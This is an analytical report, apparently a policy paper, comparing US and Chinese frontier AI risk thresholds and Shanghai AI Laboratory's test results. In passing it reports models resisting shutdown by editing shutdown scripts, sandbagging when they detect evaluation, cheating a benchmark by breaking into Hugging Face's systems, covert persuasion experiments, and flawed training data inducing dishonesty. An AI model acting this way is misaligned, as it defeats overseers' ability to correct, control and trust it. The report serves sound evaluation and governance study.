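To test attacks without human help, the laboratory used its own benchmark, PACEbench, which had 15 scenarios. Nine involved a single known vulnerability and made up 30% of the score. Three, which made up 20%, required the model to find the vulnerable machines in a larger group. One, which also made up 20%, required the model to break into one network and use it to reach a second. The last two, which together made up 30%, required the model to get past a firewall. Models had five attempts at each scenario, and the yellow line was a total score of 50%.

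Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, with 41.7%, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini with 38.3%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored 13.3%. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one, and none completed the chain. Under the weights, a model that solved all nine single-vulnerability scenarios and all three multi-machine ones would score exactly 50%, which does not cross the yellow line. It would also need to get past a firewall or complete the chain.

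### The findings of July 2025

The 18 models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. They ranged from small open-weight models to large commercial ones. Testing ended on 10 July 2025. The sample did not include Claude Opus 4 or any model from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments.

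The table gives the zones that the laboratory assigned. Reasoning models are those that work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and autonomous attacks | Green for all models |
| Biological and chemical risks | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusal of harmful requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
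| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other AI models | Yellow for most models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Covert pursuit of a different goal while appearing to follow the set one | Green for all models |
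| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without human supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents working together | None assigned |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it could not assess that risk from the abilities of a single model. American frameworks usually use the heading "AI research" for a model's ability to automate or speed up AI research, whereas the Shanghai test under that heading looked for hidden goals, so a green rating there does not mean that a model is bad at research.

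No model entered the red zone in any area, but this conclusion is an inference from limited tests. The laboratory considered existing cyber offence benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test the red line properly, and called for simulations of critical infrastructure and for cybersecurity experts to make the final judgment. It also said its short, single-session persuasion experiments could not fully assess mass manipulation. The inference was reasonable for cyber offence in 2025, since a model that cannot get through two small test networks is unlikely to bring down a power grid.

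*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* states in its abstract that no tested model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. But in the cyber section, the laboratory writes that it cannot rule out that "frontier models have crossed the yellow lines", and advises developers to strengthen safeguards for models near or beyond them. These statements can both be true if stronger models existed that the laboratory had not tested, or if its tests did not reveal everything the models could do. The laboratory reasoned as Anthropic had about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

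The cyber results also became outdated quickly. Models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported in late July 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, whereas no model in the 2025 Shanghai tests could complete a chain of known ones.

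### Persuading people and persuading machines

The laboratory recruited 8,913 people for its persuasion experiment, the most ambitious it ran. Each participant rated a statement on a subject such as nuclear energy, self-driving cars or a ban on disposable plastics from 1 to 10, talked to a model about it for more than five turns, and then rated it again. The laboratory told the model to appear helpful while moving the person towards the opposite view. The laboratory counted the attempt as a success if the rating moved in the intended direction at all, and set the yellow line at a success rate of 60%.

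Of the nine models for which the laboratory published results with human participants, only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed that line, at 63.1%. Going by these numbers, it belonged in the yellow zone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 58.3% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 57.4%, while Qwen-2.5-72B was lowest at 41.1%.

The other yellow ratings came from experiments in which the models tried to persuade o4-mini instead of a person. On the same topics, eight of ten models succeeded more than 60% of the time. On a separate set of voting questions, 20 of the 23 model versions passed 60%. The laboratory concluded that AI models are easier to persuade than people and should not simply replace them in such studies. Its abstract still attributes the yellow ratings to the models' influence on humans, although by the laboratory's own cut-off, the results with people support that rating for only one model.

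It is also hard to tell how much of the change in people's opinions was due to the models. The laboratory describes no control group that read a leaflet, talked to a human or rated the statement twice. Someone who starts at 1 can only stay there or move in the direction the model argues for, and a shift from 1 to 2 counts as a success, so some successes might have occurred without any persuasion.

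The rating for Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a foreign determination has little effect by itself. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone, but Shanghai AI Laboratory could not require either from Anthropic, which had never agreed to the framework. An American determination about a Chinese model would have the same limitation.

### How the laboratory chose its cut-offs

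The laboratory offers the clearest justification for its biological and chemical cut-offs, which it based largely on the performance of human experts. For laboratory troubleshooting, it used two sets of questions about faulty protocols. Experts had answered 38.4% of one set and 79% of the other correctly, so their error rates were 61.6% and 21%, or 41.3% on average. A model crosses the yellow line when its average error rate is lower than the experts'. No model had crossed the line, but the closest was within four percentage points.

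A second cut-off combines a model's knowledge of biological hazards with its willingness to share it. It is the average of four figures: the error rates on two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. For the first knowledge test, the laboratory used an expert score of 60.5%. For the second, it provisionally assumed that an expert would score 80%. It also wanted models to refuse at least 80% of the requests in each set. The calculation is

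(39.5% + 20% + 80% + 80%) ÷ 4 ≈ 55%.

A model that averages below this line is in the yellow zone. The laboratory calculated a line of 51.3% for chemistry in much the same way.

These lines at least refer to something outside the tests, but the human baselines are weak. The 60.5% score came from two experts working without outside resources. Every model beat it, including a small Qwen model that scored 73.5%, and the laboratory suspected that the test had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also noted that earlier studies of a range of models had found no significant uplift over the internet alone, at a time when GPT-4 was already answering 60 to 75% of such questions correctly. Beating the experts on a written test may therefore be weak evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon.

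The cyber and persuasion cut-offs are less well justified. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* presents them as recommendations based on the experimental results. The laboratory does not explain why an attacker becomes much more dangerous with a model that can solve 17 hacking challenges than with one that can solve 16. Nor does it connect a 60% success rate in short conversations with manipulation on a scale that would threaten society. All the cyber scores fell on the safe side of round-number cut-offs that the laboratory proposed after seeing the scores. A stricter tester could have used the same results but set the autonomous-attack line at 40%, which would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the yellow zone.

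An alternative is to base thresholds on expected harm, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do for cyber and biological misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They hope to make thresholds comparable across companies. Starting with harm resembles the order of work that Koessler and colleagues recommended. The Shanghai method also starts with threats, but it loses much of the connection to them when it turns a scenario into a benchmark score. The advantage of benchmarks is that another laboratory can repeat the test, whereas estimates of expected harm depend on assumptions about attackers that two governments might dispute.

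The laboratory acknowledged these weaknesses, describing its cyber and biological cut-offs as preliminary references and asking for more detailed threat modelling before anyone relied on them. It also did not base its findings on scores alone. Most models scored below the lines for biological and chemical knowledge, but the laboratory said only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for them. Two testers could therefore report different findings from identical scores.

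### What could move a model across a line

The quickest way for a model to leave the yellow zone for biological knowledge is to refuse more harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions correctly on both knowledge tests and refuses 80% of harmful requests. Its safety score is 47.5%, which is in the yellow zone. If it refuses all harmful requests, with its knowledge unchanged, its score rises to 57.5%, which is in the green zone.

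This fits the 45-degree principle, under which better safety can make up for greater capability. The principle makes some sense for a service that the developer controls, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests is less useful to an attacker. Refusals offer far less protection once outsiders can retrain the model. An open-weight model could therefore be green at release and yellow a week later if outsiders retrain it to comply.

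Results also depend on how testers run the model. Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the hacking challenges with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on. In biology, the laboratory ran several benchmarks without the external tools they were designed for, and it described its tests as "low-elicitation". It thought that more effort to draw out the models' abilities might show that they had already crossed the line for laboratory troubleshooting.

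The laboratory also did not test all the American and Chinese models under the same conditions. It used commercial models through their developers' online services and ran most of the open-weight models on its own computers. In its discussion of persuasion, the laboratory acknowledged that hidden filters on a commercial service could make a model look less persuasive or more cautious. Comparing the models without such filters would require the American companies' cooperation.

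In discussing the limits of its biological tests, the laboratory cited OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent and the protections Anthropic had activated for Claude Opus 4, evidence that its own benchmarks could not provide. It took both as signs that the risks were developing faster than evaluation frameworks could capture. The laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institution, cited these American determinations within weeks of their publication and without first reproducing the companies' tests. It did not treat the ratings as binding.

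### The update of February 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* on 15 February 2026. The report points to rapid growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, the spread of autonomous agents, and the increasing use of open-weight models. It updates five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

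It covers 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. They include GLM-4.7 from Zhipu and MiniMax-M2.1, so the laboratory had now tested models from two of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Models from Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent also appear for the first time. The five American models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Several of the new tests follow models over a longer period or in less artificial settings. The laboratory expanded PACEbench from 15 to 32 environments. It studied "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits from its own memory or from tools it has made. It also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting there might not make them less safe. In a new self-replication scenario, it tested how models behave under a persistent threat of shutdown.

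Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than the previous generation. In the deception experiments, training on data that was only 1 to 5% flawed could make a model dishonest across many subjects. A small amount of bad data may therefore make a model less safe even if it becomes no more capable. This is a problem for any threshold that testers check only once, before a developer or user trains the model further.

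The laboratory also tested remedies this time. Special training reduced the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36% without harming its general abilities. Having AI systems play opposing teams of attackers and defenders made them better at repairing vulnerabilities. Simple safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that had learned unsafe behaviour.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is less useful than the 2025 report for determining a model's risk zone. The 2025 overview table gave a zone for each test, but the corresponding table in version 1.5 only describes the tests. Neither its abstract nor its introduction places any of the 13 models in a zone. Scores are also difficult to compare with the earlier results, because 50% on 32 environments is not equivalent to 50% on the original 15.

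The five updated areas do not include biological and chemical risks. This is a serious gap for comparing Chinese and American findings, since the US determinations of 2025 mainly concerned biological weapons. The laboratory had been unable to clear most of the older models in this field, and the newer ones probably contain more relevant knowledge.

### Who uses the framework

Version 1.5 appears to be the latest report in the series, and no developer appears to have adopted the framework. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University lists the original *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any. Even if some have used its tests, safety institutions have no models of their own to withhold when a score crosses a line.

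The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, appeared four months after the Shanghai framework. It lists a framework for each of five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The July 2025 scores suggest one reason Chinese developers might be reluctant to adopt the Shanghai framework. All eight DeepSeek and Alibaba models in the sample fell below the 55% line for hazardous biological knowledge, several of them because they refused so few harmful requests. A developer that followed the framework strictly would have had to treat each of those models as at least possibly yellow, improve its safeguards and control its deployment. Developers give up most of that control when they publish a model's weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek could have accepted the framework's general aims easily, but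 applying its cut-offs might have meant delaying or withholding the open releases that much of their reputation depends on.

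## Whether US and Chinese thresholds measure the same thing

A US capability determination can help Chinese negotiators only if its threshold corresponds to something Chinese testers also measure. Two thresholds are comparable only if they match in five ways. They must concern the same harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen, and the same actor, meaning the person or group the model would help. They must use the same baseline, which is what that actor could do without the model. Testers must work under the same conditions, with similar elicitation and with the model's safeguards either on or off in both cases. Reaching the threshold must also have the same consequence for the developer. If any of these differs, two competent laboratories can test the same model and report opposite findings.

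### The biological thresholds side by side

Biological weapons are the best basis for comparison, because they dominated the US determinations of 2025 and Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested for them. The table gives one biological threshold from each of four frameworks. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. METR quoted the OpenAI and Google wording in December 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still gave the same text for OpenAI in July 2026. The Shanghai wording dates from July 2025. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists version 1.5 as the current release, but that update left out biology.

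| Condition | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, uplift level 1 | Shanghai, yellow lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Known" biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Known, enhanced or new biological agents |
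| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Anyone from a novice to an organisation with hundreds of researchers |
| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | Scores of human experts |
| Test conditions | No tests fixed in advance | Elicitation required, but no score in the threshold | "Reference scenarios", with safeguards left out of account | Fixed question sets, low elicitation, refusals counted in one of the two scores |
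| Consequence | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Safeguards before deployment and security controls during development | Security and deployment measures | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |

The four are most alike in the harm they cover, but they still differ. A model that helped someone make a toxin capable of killing a few people might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe. Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold also included them in 2025, but its successor covers only chemical and biological weapons. Google also measures expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers as well as the model's capabilities.

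The differences grow at the next level up. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19. In 2025, Anthropic's equivalent threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The Shanghai laboratory's test report proposes only yellow lines for biology, so it contains no score to compare with either company's threshold.

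The word "novice" can mislead translators because OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while the Shanghai report uses it for someone with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. A physics graduate with no biology would probably fit both the Shanghai definition and Anthropic's description of a person with a basic technical background, while a biology graduate would fit only Anthropic's. The Shanghai laboratory also did not tie its yellow lines to one kind of attacker, because it assumed that a model good at laboratory troubleshooting would give significant uplift to novices, skilled individuals and groups of a few dozen people.

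The choice of baseline affects the result even when everyone agrees on what the model can do. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, a 20% chance with the AI models anyone can download today, and a 30% chance with a new model. The new model triples the novice's chances relative to 2021 but raises them by only half relative to today. A developer of open-weight models would benefit from using today's baseline, because each earlier release makes the next one look less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

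OpenAI and Google ask how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. The Shanghai laboratory uses a different baseline, asking whether the model does better than an expert on a written test. That does not directly measure what the attacker could have done alone. A model that matches an expert could add little if the attacker is also an expert, while one that falls short of an expert could still greatly help a novice.

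Anthropic no longer names the tests that would show a model has reached its thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anyone who adopted the wording of those thresholds today would therefore have to devise their own tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet give such detail in advance, and concedes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

Anthropic's policy contains two sets of consequences, which complicates the apparent similarity in the table. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the first set, the protections that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do. The second set contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. These say that every frontier developer should make a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm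 by using a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of these recommendations alone. If the Chinese government wanted to match the American consequence, it would first have to choose which set to match.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini

Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini allow a direct comparison of US and Chinese thresholds, because the Shanghai laboratory tested both in the summer of 2025, within months of their release. The laboratory did not name the models for which it could not rule out the yellow zone in biology, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* contains the scores and formulas needed to work out whether these two were among them.

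On laboratory troubleshooting, Sonnet 4 and o4-mini had the two lowest average error rates in the sample, at 45.8% and 45.1%. Both were above the yellow line, and so on the safe side of it. The line is the experts' average error rate, 41.3%. On one of the two sets of questions, in which the model has to find a mistake planted in a protocol, both models got about 45% right, while experts got 38.4%. The laboratory thought this could be a "concerning threshold crossing". On the other set, which is multiple choice, both models scored 14 or 15 points below the experts.

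The results for hazardous knowledge were less reassuring. A model is in the yellow zone here if its combined score for knowledge and refusals is below 55%. The table adds a small Alibaba model for comparison.

| | Average error rate on knowledge tests | Average refusal rate | Combined score | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 90.7% | 56.5% | Green |
| o4-mini | 10.7% | 87.4% | 49.0% | Yellow |
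| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.8% | 38.5% | 34.6% | Yellow |
| Values behind the yellow line | 29.8% | 80% | 55% | |

Sonnet 4 was therefore in the green zone on both biological tests. Only one other model of the 18, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, was in the green zone for hazardous knowledge. In chemistry, Sonnet 4 scored 47.9% and o4-mini scored 51.1%, both below the line of 51.3%.

Their developers had reached milder conclusions. Anthropic had kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 protections, and OpenAI had not rated o4-mini High in biology. ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating.

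The Chinese biological scores and the American finding agree for Sonnet 4, although the laboratory's general warning about low elicitation applies to this model too. They differ for o4-mini, but there is no sign of a factual dispute. OpenAI could accept that o4-mini correctly answered 87.7% of the questions on one hazardous knowledge test and still deny that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon. The Shanghai researchers themselves wrote that the most direct way to measure the risk would be to test how much a model improves people's abilities, and that their question sets were a substitute for this.

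Wording explains part of the difference. A yellow line is an early warning, so a model should cross it before it can do what OpenAI's High level describes, and o4-mini can consistently be rated yellow but not High. But nobody has shown that models score 55% on the Shanghai test before they can give a novice meaningful help.

The difference in test methods explains more. The laboratory counted refusals in its score for hazardous knowledge, whereas Anthropic ran the weapons-planning trial behind its finding on a version of the model without safeguards. The laboratory's combined score puts Sonnet 4 in green and Qwen-2.5-7B in yellow, but excluding refusals would reverse those positions. Sonnet 4 and o4-mini both had error rates on the knowledge tests below the 29.8% behind the yellow line, so both would cross it. Qwen-2.5-7B's error rate was slightly above 29.8%, so it would be in green.

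Both methods are reasonable. The combined score better indicates what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while the knowledge tests better indicate what someone who stole the weights could. If a negotiator cited "the biological result for Sonnet 4" without specifying the method, the citation could support either side.

Testers in 2026 address this by testing several versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model with full safeguards, with only the separate biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. With only the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening of dangerous orders. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. All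 these versions had the same underlying model, so whether GPT-6.2 Astra refused depended on the configuration tested.

### One model on both sides of a line

Elicitation can have the same effect as safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory ran o4-mini with high reasoning effort but tested Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode off. It tested the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both ways, and that model's average error rate on the troubleshooting questions was 54.5% with reasoning off and 48.3% with it on.

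The next step is an illustration and not a test result. If reasoning helped Sonnet 4 as much as it had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its error rate would fall from 45.8% to about 39.5%. The yellow line is at 41.3%, so the same model would be green with reasoning off and yellow with it on:

- Reasoning off: 45.8%, above the line, green
- Reasoning on: 45.8% − 6.3 = 39.5%, below the line, yellow

The questions, the threshold and the model's weights would be identical in both cases. The assumed gain is not unusually large, since Alibaba's two Qwen-3 models improved by about 10 and 13 points when the laboratory turned their reasoning on. If an American tester reported that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold and a Chinese tester reported that it had not, each could repeat the other's work and find no mistake.

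Extra reasoning effort can make a model look safer as well as more dangerous. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed more knowledge of toxic proteins but also refused 95.6% of one set of harmful requests, up from 67.9%. Its combined score for hazardous knowledge rose from 49.8% to 52.9%, closer to the safer green zone. Qwen-3-32B's score fell from 36.9% to 21.2%, mainly because it refused less. Two governments comparing results would therefore need to know which settings produced each score, because adding a fixed margin cannot correct for different settings.

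Such effects matter most for models that score near the 41.3% threshold, and current models may be well past it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. If that holds for the Shanghai questions, the best American and Chinese models would all cross the threshold under any reasonable test settings. Testers would then agree about these models, but the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

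### Cyber offence

In cyber offence, the thresholds mark different levels of the same danger. The Shanghai yellow line for autonomous attack is based on how well a model exploits known vulnerabilities in a test network, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find unknown ones in many well-defended real systems. A model that OpenAI correctly rates Critical would almost certainly cross the Shanghai line, but a model could cross that line while still far from Critical. Negotiators could use this ordering even though the thresholds are not equivalent. For example, a Chinese tester could reasonably treat OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the model is at least yellow.

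Who carries out the attack is less of a problem for comparing thresholds for cyberattacks than for biology, since both sides distinguish between a model that assists a human attacker and one that attacks alone. Baselines are a bigger problem. The Shanghai tests use hacking challenges with a record of how quickly human teams first solved them. In 2025, most models could solve only challenges that had taken people less than 11 minutes. The yellow line is based only on the share of challenges solved, so it does not show how much time a model would save a human attacker.

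The number of attempts allowed per task is another hidden condition. The Shanghai laboratory allowed one attempt at each hacking challenge but five at each autonomous attack. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at every task would score about 20% with one attempt per task. With five independent attempts, it would score about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if one success were enough. The same model would therefore fall below a 50% threshold with one attempt and above it with five.

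The consequences of crossing a threshold differ most at the highest risk levels. The Shanghai framework calls for a halt at its red line. OpenAI's Critical level calls for safeguards during development, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra. It is uncertain whether Astra would also cross the Shanghai red line, because the Shanghai laboratory wants cybersecurity experts to make the final judgment. If they decided that it did, Chinese officials would expect the developer to stop and fix the problem before continuing, while OpenAI would consider its safeguards sufficient to proceed.

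Anthropic is harder to compare because the four thresholds that open its policy's recommendations don't include one for cyberattacks. Two are on chemical and biological weapons, one is on sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one is on automated research.

### Whether shared categories are enough

Negotiators may not need perfect agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus among developers that the threshold is whether a model can significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats, compared with other resources. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover biological weapons in some form, which also suggests convergence. Anterola and colleagues compared the exact wording and concluded that Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High level both describe significant uplift to people with some technical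 expertise who want known weapons. The Shanghai laboratory's scenarios include much the same danger under the name "Threshold Reduction".

Governments could already put "help for non-experts in making known biological weapons" on an agenda and expect scientists in both countries to understand it. They could also exchange warnings about particular models, as long as each warning came with its evidence. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the Shanghai laboratory compares it with experts, but this difference hardly matters for these purposes.

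Differences between thresholds become a problem when reaching a threshold triggers a duty. If the two governments had agreed in early 2025 to notify each other whenever a domestic model reached "the biological threshold", the United States would have reported a few models that year, starting with Claude Opus 4. If China had used the Shanghai line for hazardous knowledge, it would have had to report every DeepSeek and Alibaba model in the July sample, including Qwen-2.5-7B. American officials might have read the long Chinese list as an admission of recklessness, while Chinese officials might have wondered why the United States had not reported GPT-4o, which also fell below the Shanghai line.

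Even American companies use the same labels for different things. In the versions that METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model High if it gives a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a STEM education, meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's High level can cover both cases, and its Critical level concerns new threats or full automation. A model that helped a beginner make a known pathogen could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI. A treaty that referred to "critical" models would need to specify which company's definition applied.

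Some of the vagueness comes from terms that the frameworks share. Stelling and colleagues cite "severe" as a term that companies use without measurable conditions, and Google's current threshold depends on it. "Meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues object to, has the same weakness. Two delegations could agree to a sentence containing both terms and still understand their obligations differently.

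The European Union has one law on general-purpose AI and one office to apply it. Even so, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are still hard to compare across companies, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The United States and China are unlikely to do better by agreeing on headings alone.

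The objection is therefore stronger than the reply for any agreement that attaches obligations to a threshold, and weaker for one that only names dangers or exchanges evidence. A US determination can already serve as evidence if the test conditions come with it. American wording can serve as a first draft of a shared threshold, but the drafters would have to add the baseline and the test conditions. Using a determination as a precedent or a binding verdict would also require agreement on the consequence of crossing the threshold, where OpenAI's Critical level and the Shanghai red line differ most.

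Both sides are still revising their frameworks, so they could bring them closer together. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their AI rules, including their standards of evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three contributors from Zhipu and five from Concordia AI, so staff at one of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments have now helped write a framework. It covers open-weight models, which give Chinese developers a practical reason to test with safeguards off. Biological results from such tests would be much easier to compare with Anthropic's than the combined scores from 2025 are.

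## What the Chinese and US governments have accepted so far

Neither the Chinese nor the US government appears to have adopted an American company's capability threshold as official policy, but both have reacted to the companies' findings. Chinese officials have repeated some of the warnings but rejected the remedy one company proposed, and US officials have begun to intervene in decisions about releasing models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, though they have not published a definition of an incident.

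### How China grades AI risks

China's broadest official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the similarly named Shanghai framework. The third version came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

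TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers risks from chatbots that invent facts to systems that escape human control. The committee grades each risk by the AI's setting, its "level of intelligence", and how widely people use it. Developers and operators should match their safeguards to the grade. The committee introduced grading in the previous version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

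American capability thresholds depend mostly on the model itself. OpenAI would rate a model Critical for cyberattack however many people used it. Under the Chinese principle, the same model could receive a low grade while a laboratory runs it offline and a high grade after an electricity company connects it to its control room. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know where or how widely people will use it, so it could not determine the grade at release. An American determination could still inform the grade, but only as evidence of the model's level of intelligence.

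The grading principle sets no test score or level of ability at which a developer must act. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website, 央广网, reported that the new version puts more emphasis on grading but mentioned no such threshold either. This is weak evidence that the detailed grading rules, which TC260 placed in an appendix, are also qualitative.

The framework is guidance, not law. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives companies a reason to meet it in advance. The interviewer added that the new version draws "red lines" around downloading and using open-source models. These are bans on what people may do with a model, whereas the Shanghai framework's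 red lines limit how dangerous a model may become.

Chinese officials also plan to check compliance. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which helped draft the framework, told state media that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak safety guardrails. An official who wanted to repeat an American company's tests would therefore be relying on a domestic testing system that is still being built.

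### Foreign evidence without foreign names

TC260 uses evidence from abroad without naming the source. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, the committee cites "industry reports" of three kinds of incident. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

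The last description closely matches the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI reported in July 2026. If that was the source, a committee working under a Chinese regulator accepted an American company's account of its own failure and put it into national guidance within about seven weeks. The committee used the account as evidence for a general point about AI, which did not require mentioning OpenAI, its framework or its ratings.

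Borrowing ideas without naming their source is politically easy, but it limits how negotiators can use them. A Chinese official could discuss models that cheat on tests without conceding anything to OpenAI. But to agree that a particular model had crossed a particular capability threshold, the official would have to name the model and say whose test counted.

TC260 also criticizes closed models, which most American determinations concern. It argues that the developer of a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, that the rules are opaque, and that outsiders struggle to audit them. It criticizes open models as well, because users can remove or weaken their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Both criticisms are fair, and the one about closed models applies directly to determinations that rest on evidence only the company can see.

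The committee wants countries to study "consensus" principles for catastrophic AI risks and to align their rules and technical standards. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a suitable platform. So Chinese drafters are open to common standards in principle, but they would probably prefer to develop them in an international body rather than take them from an American company's policy.

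Concern about loss of control dates to the first version, in September 2024, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. *The AI arms race has a new front* instead credits the September version with adding it to the list of dangers. In the first version, the drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The preface to the 2026 version warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

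The Chinese government recognised this danger before any American company had announced a determination, so it can put the subject on an agenda without American findings. It would still need those findings, or its own tests, to identify which existing models are dangerous.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

A research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is working on a different kind of test. In July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the six qualities the benchmark will measure: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to cover 31 risks in five categories.

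Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. They want to measure how often a model makes up facts, whether it leaks data, and how well it resists "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

These tests mainly examine how a model behaves, rather than what it could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. Chen's report does not mention any capability threshold, and none of the six qualities corresponds to the biological or cyber thresholds in American frameworks.

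Jailbreak resistance is the most useful area of overlap between Chinese and US approaches. A Chinese benchmark could measure whether safeguards like those of OpenAI and Anthropic withstand jailbreaks. The results would help establish what a developer must do after a capability determination, though they could not be used to make the determination.

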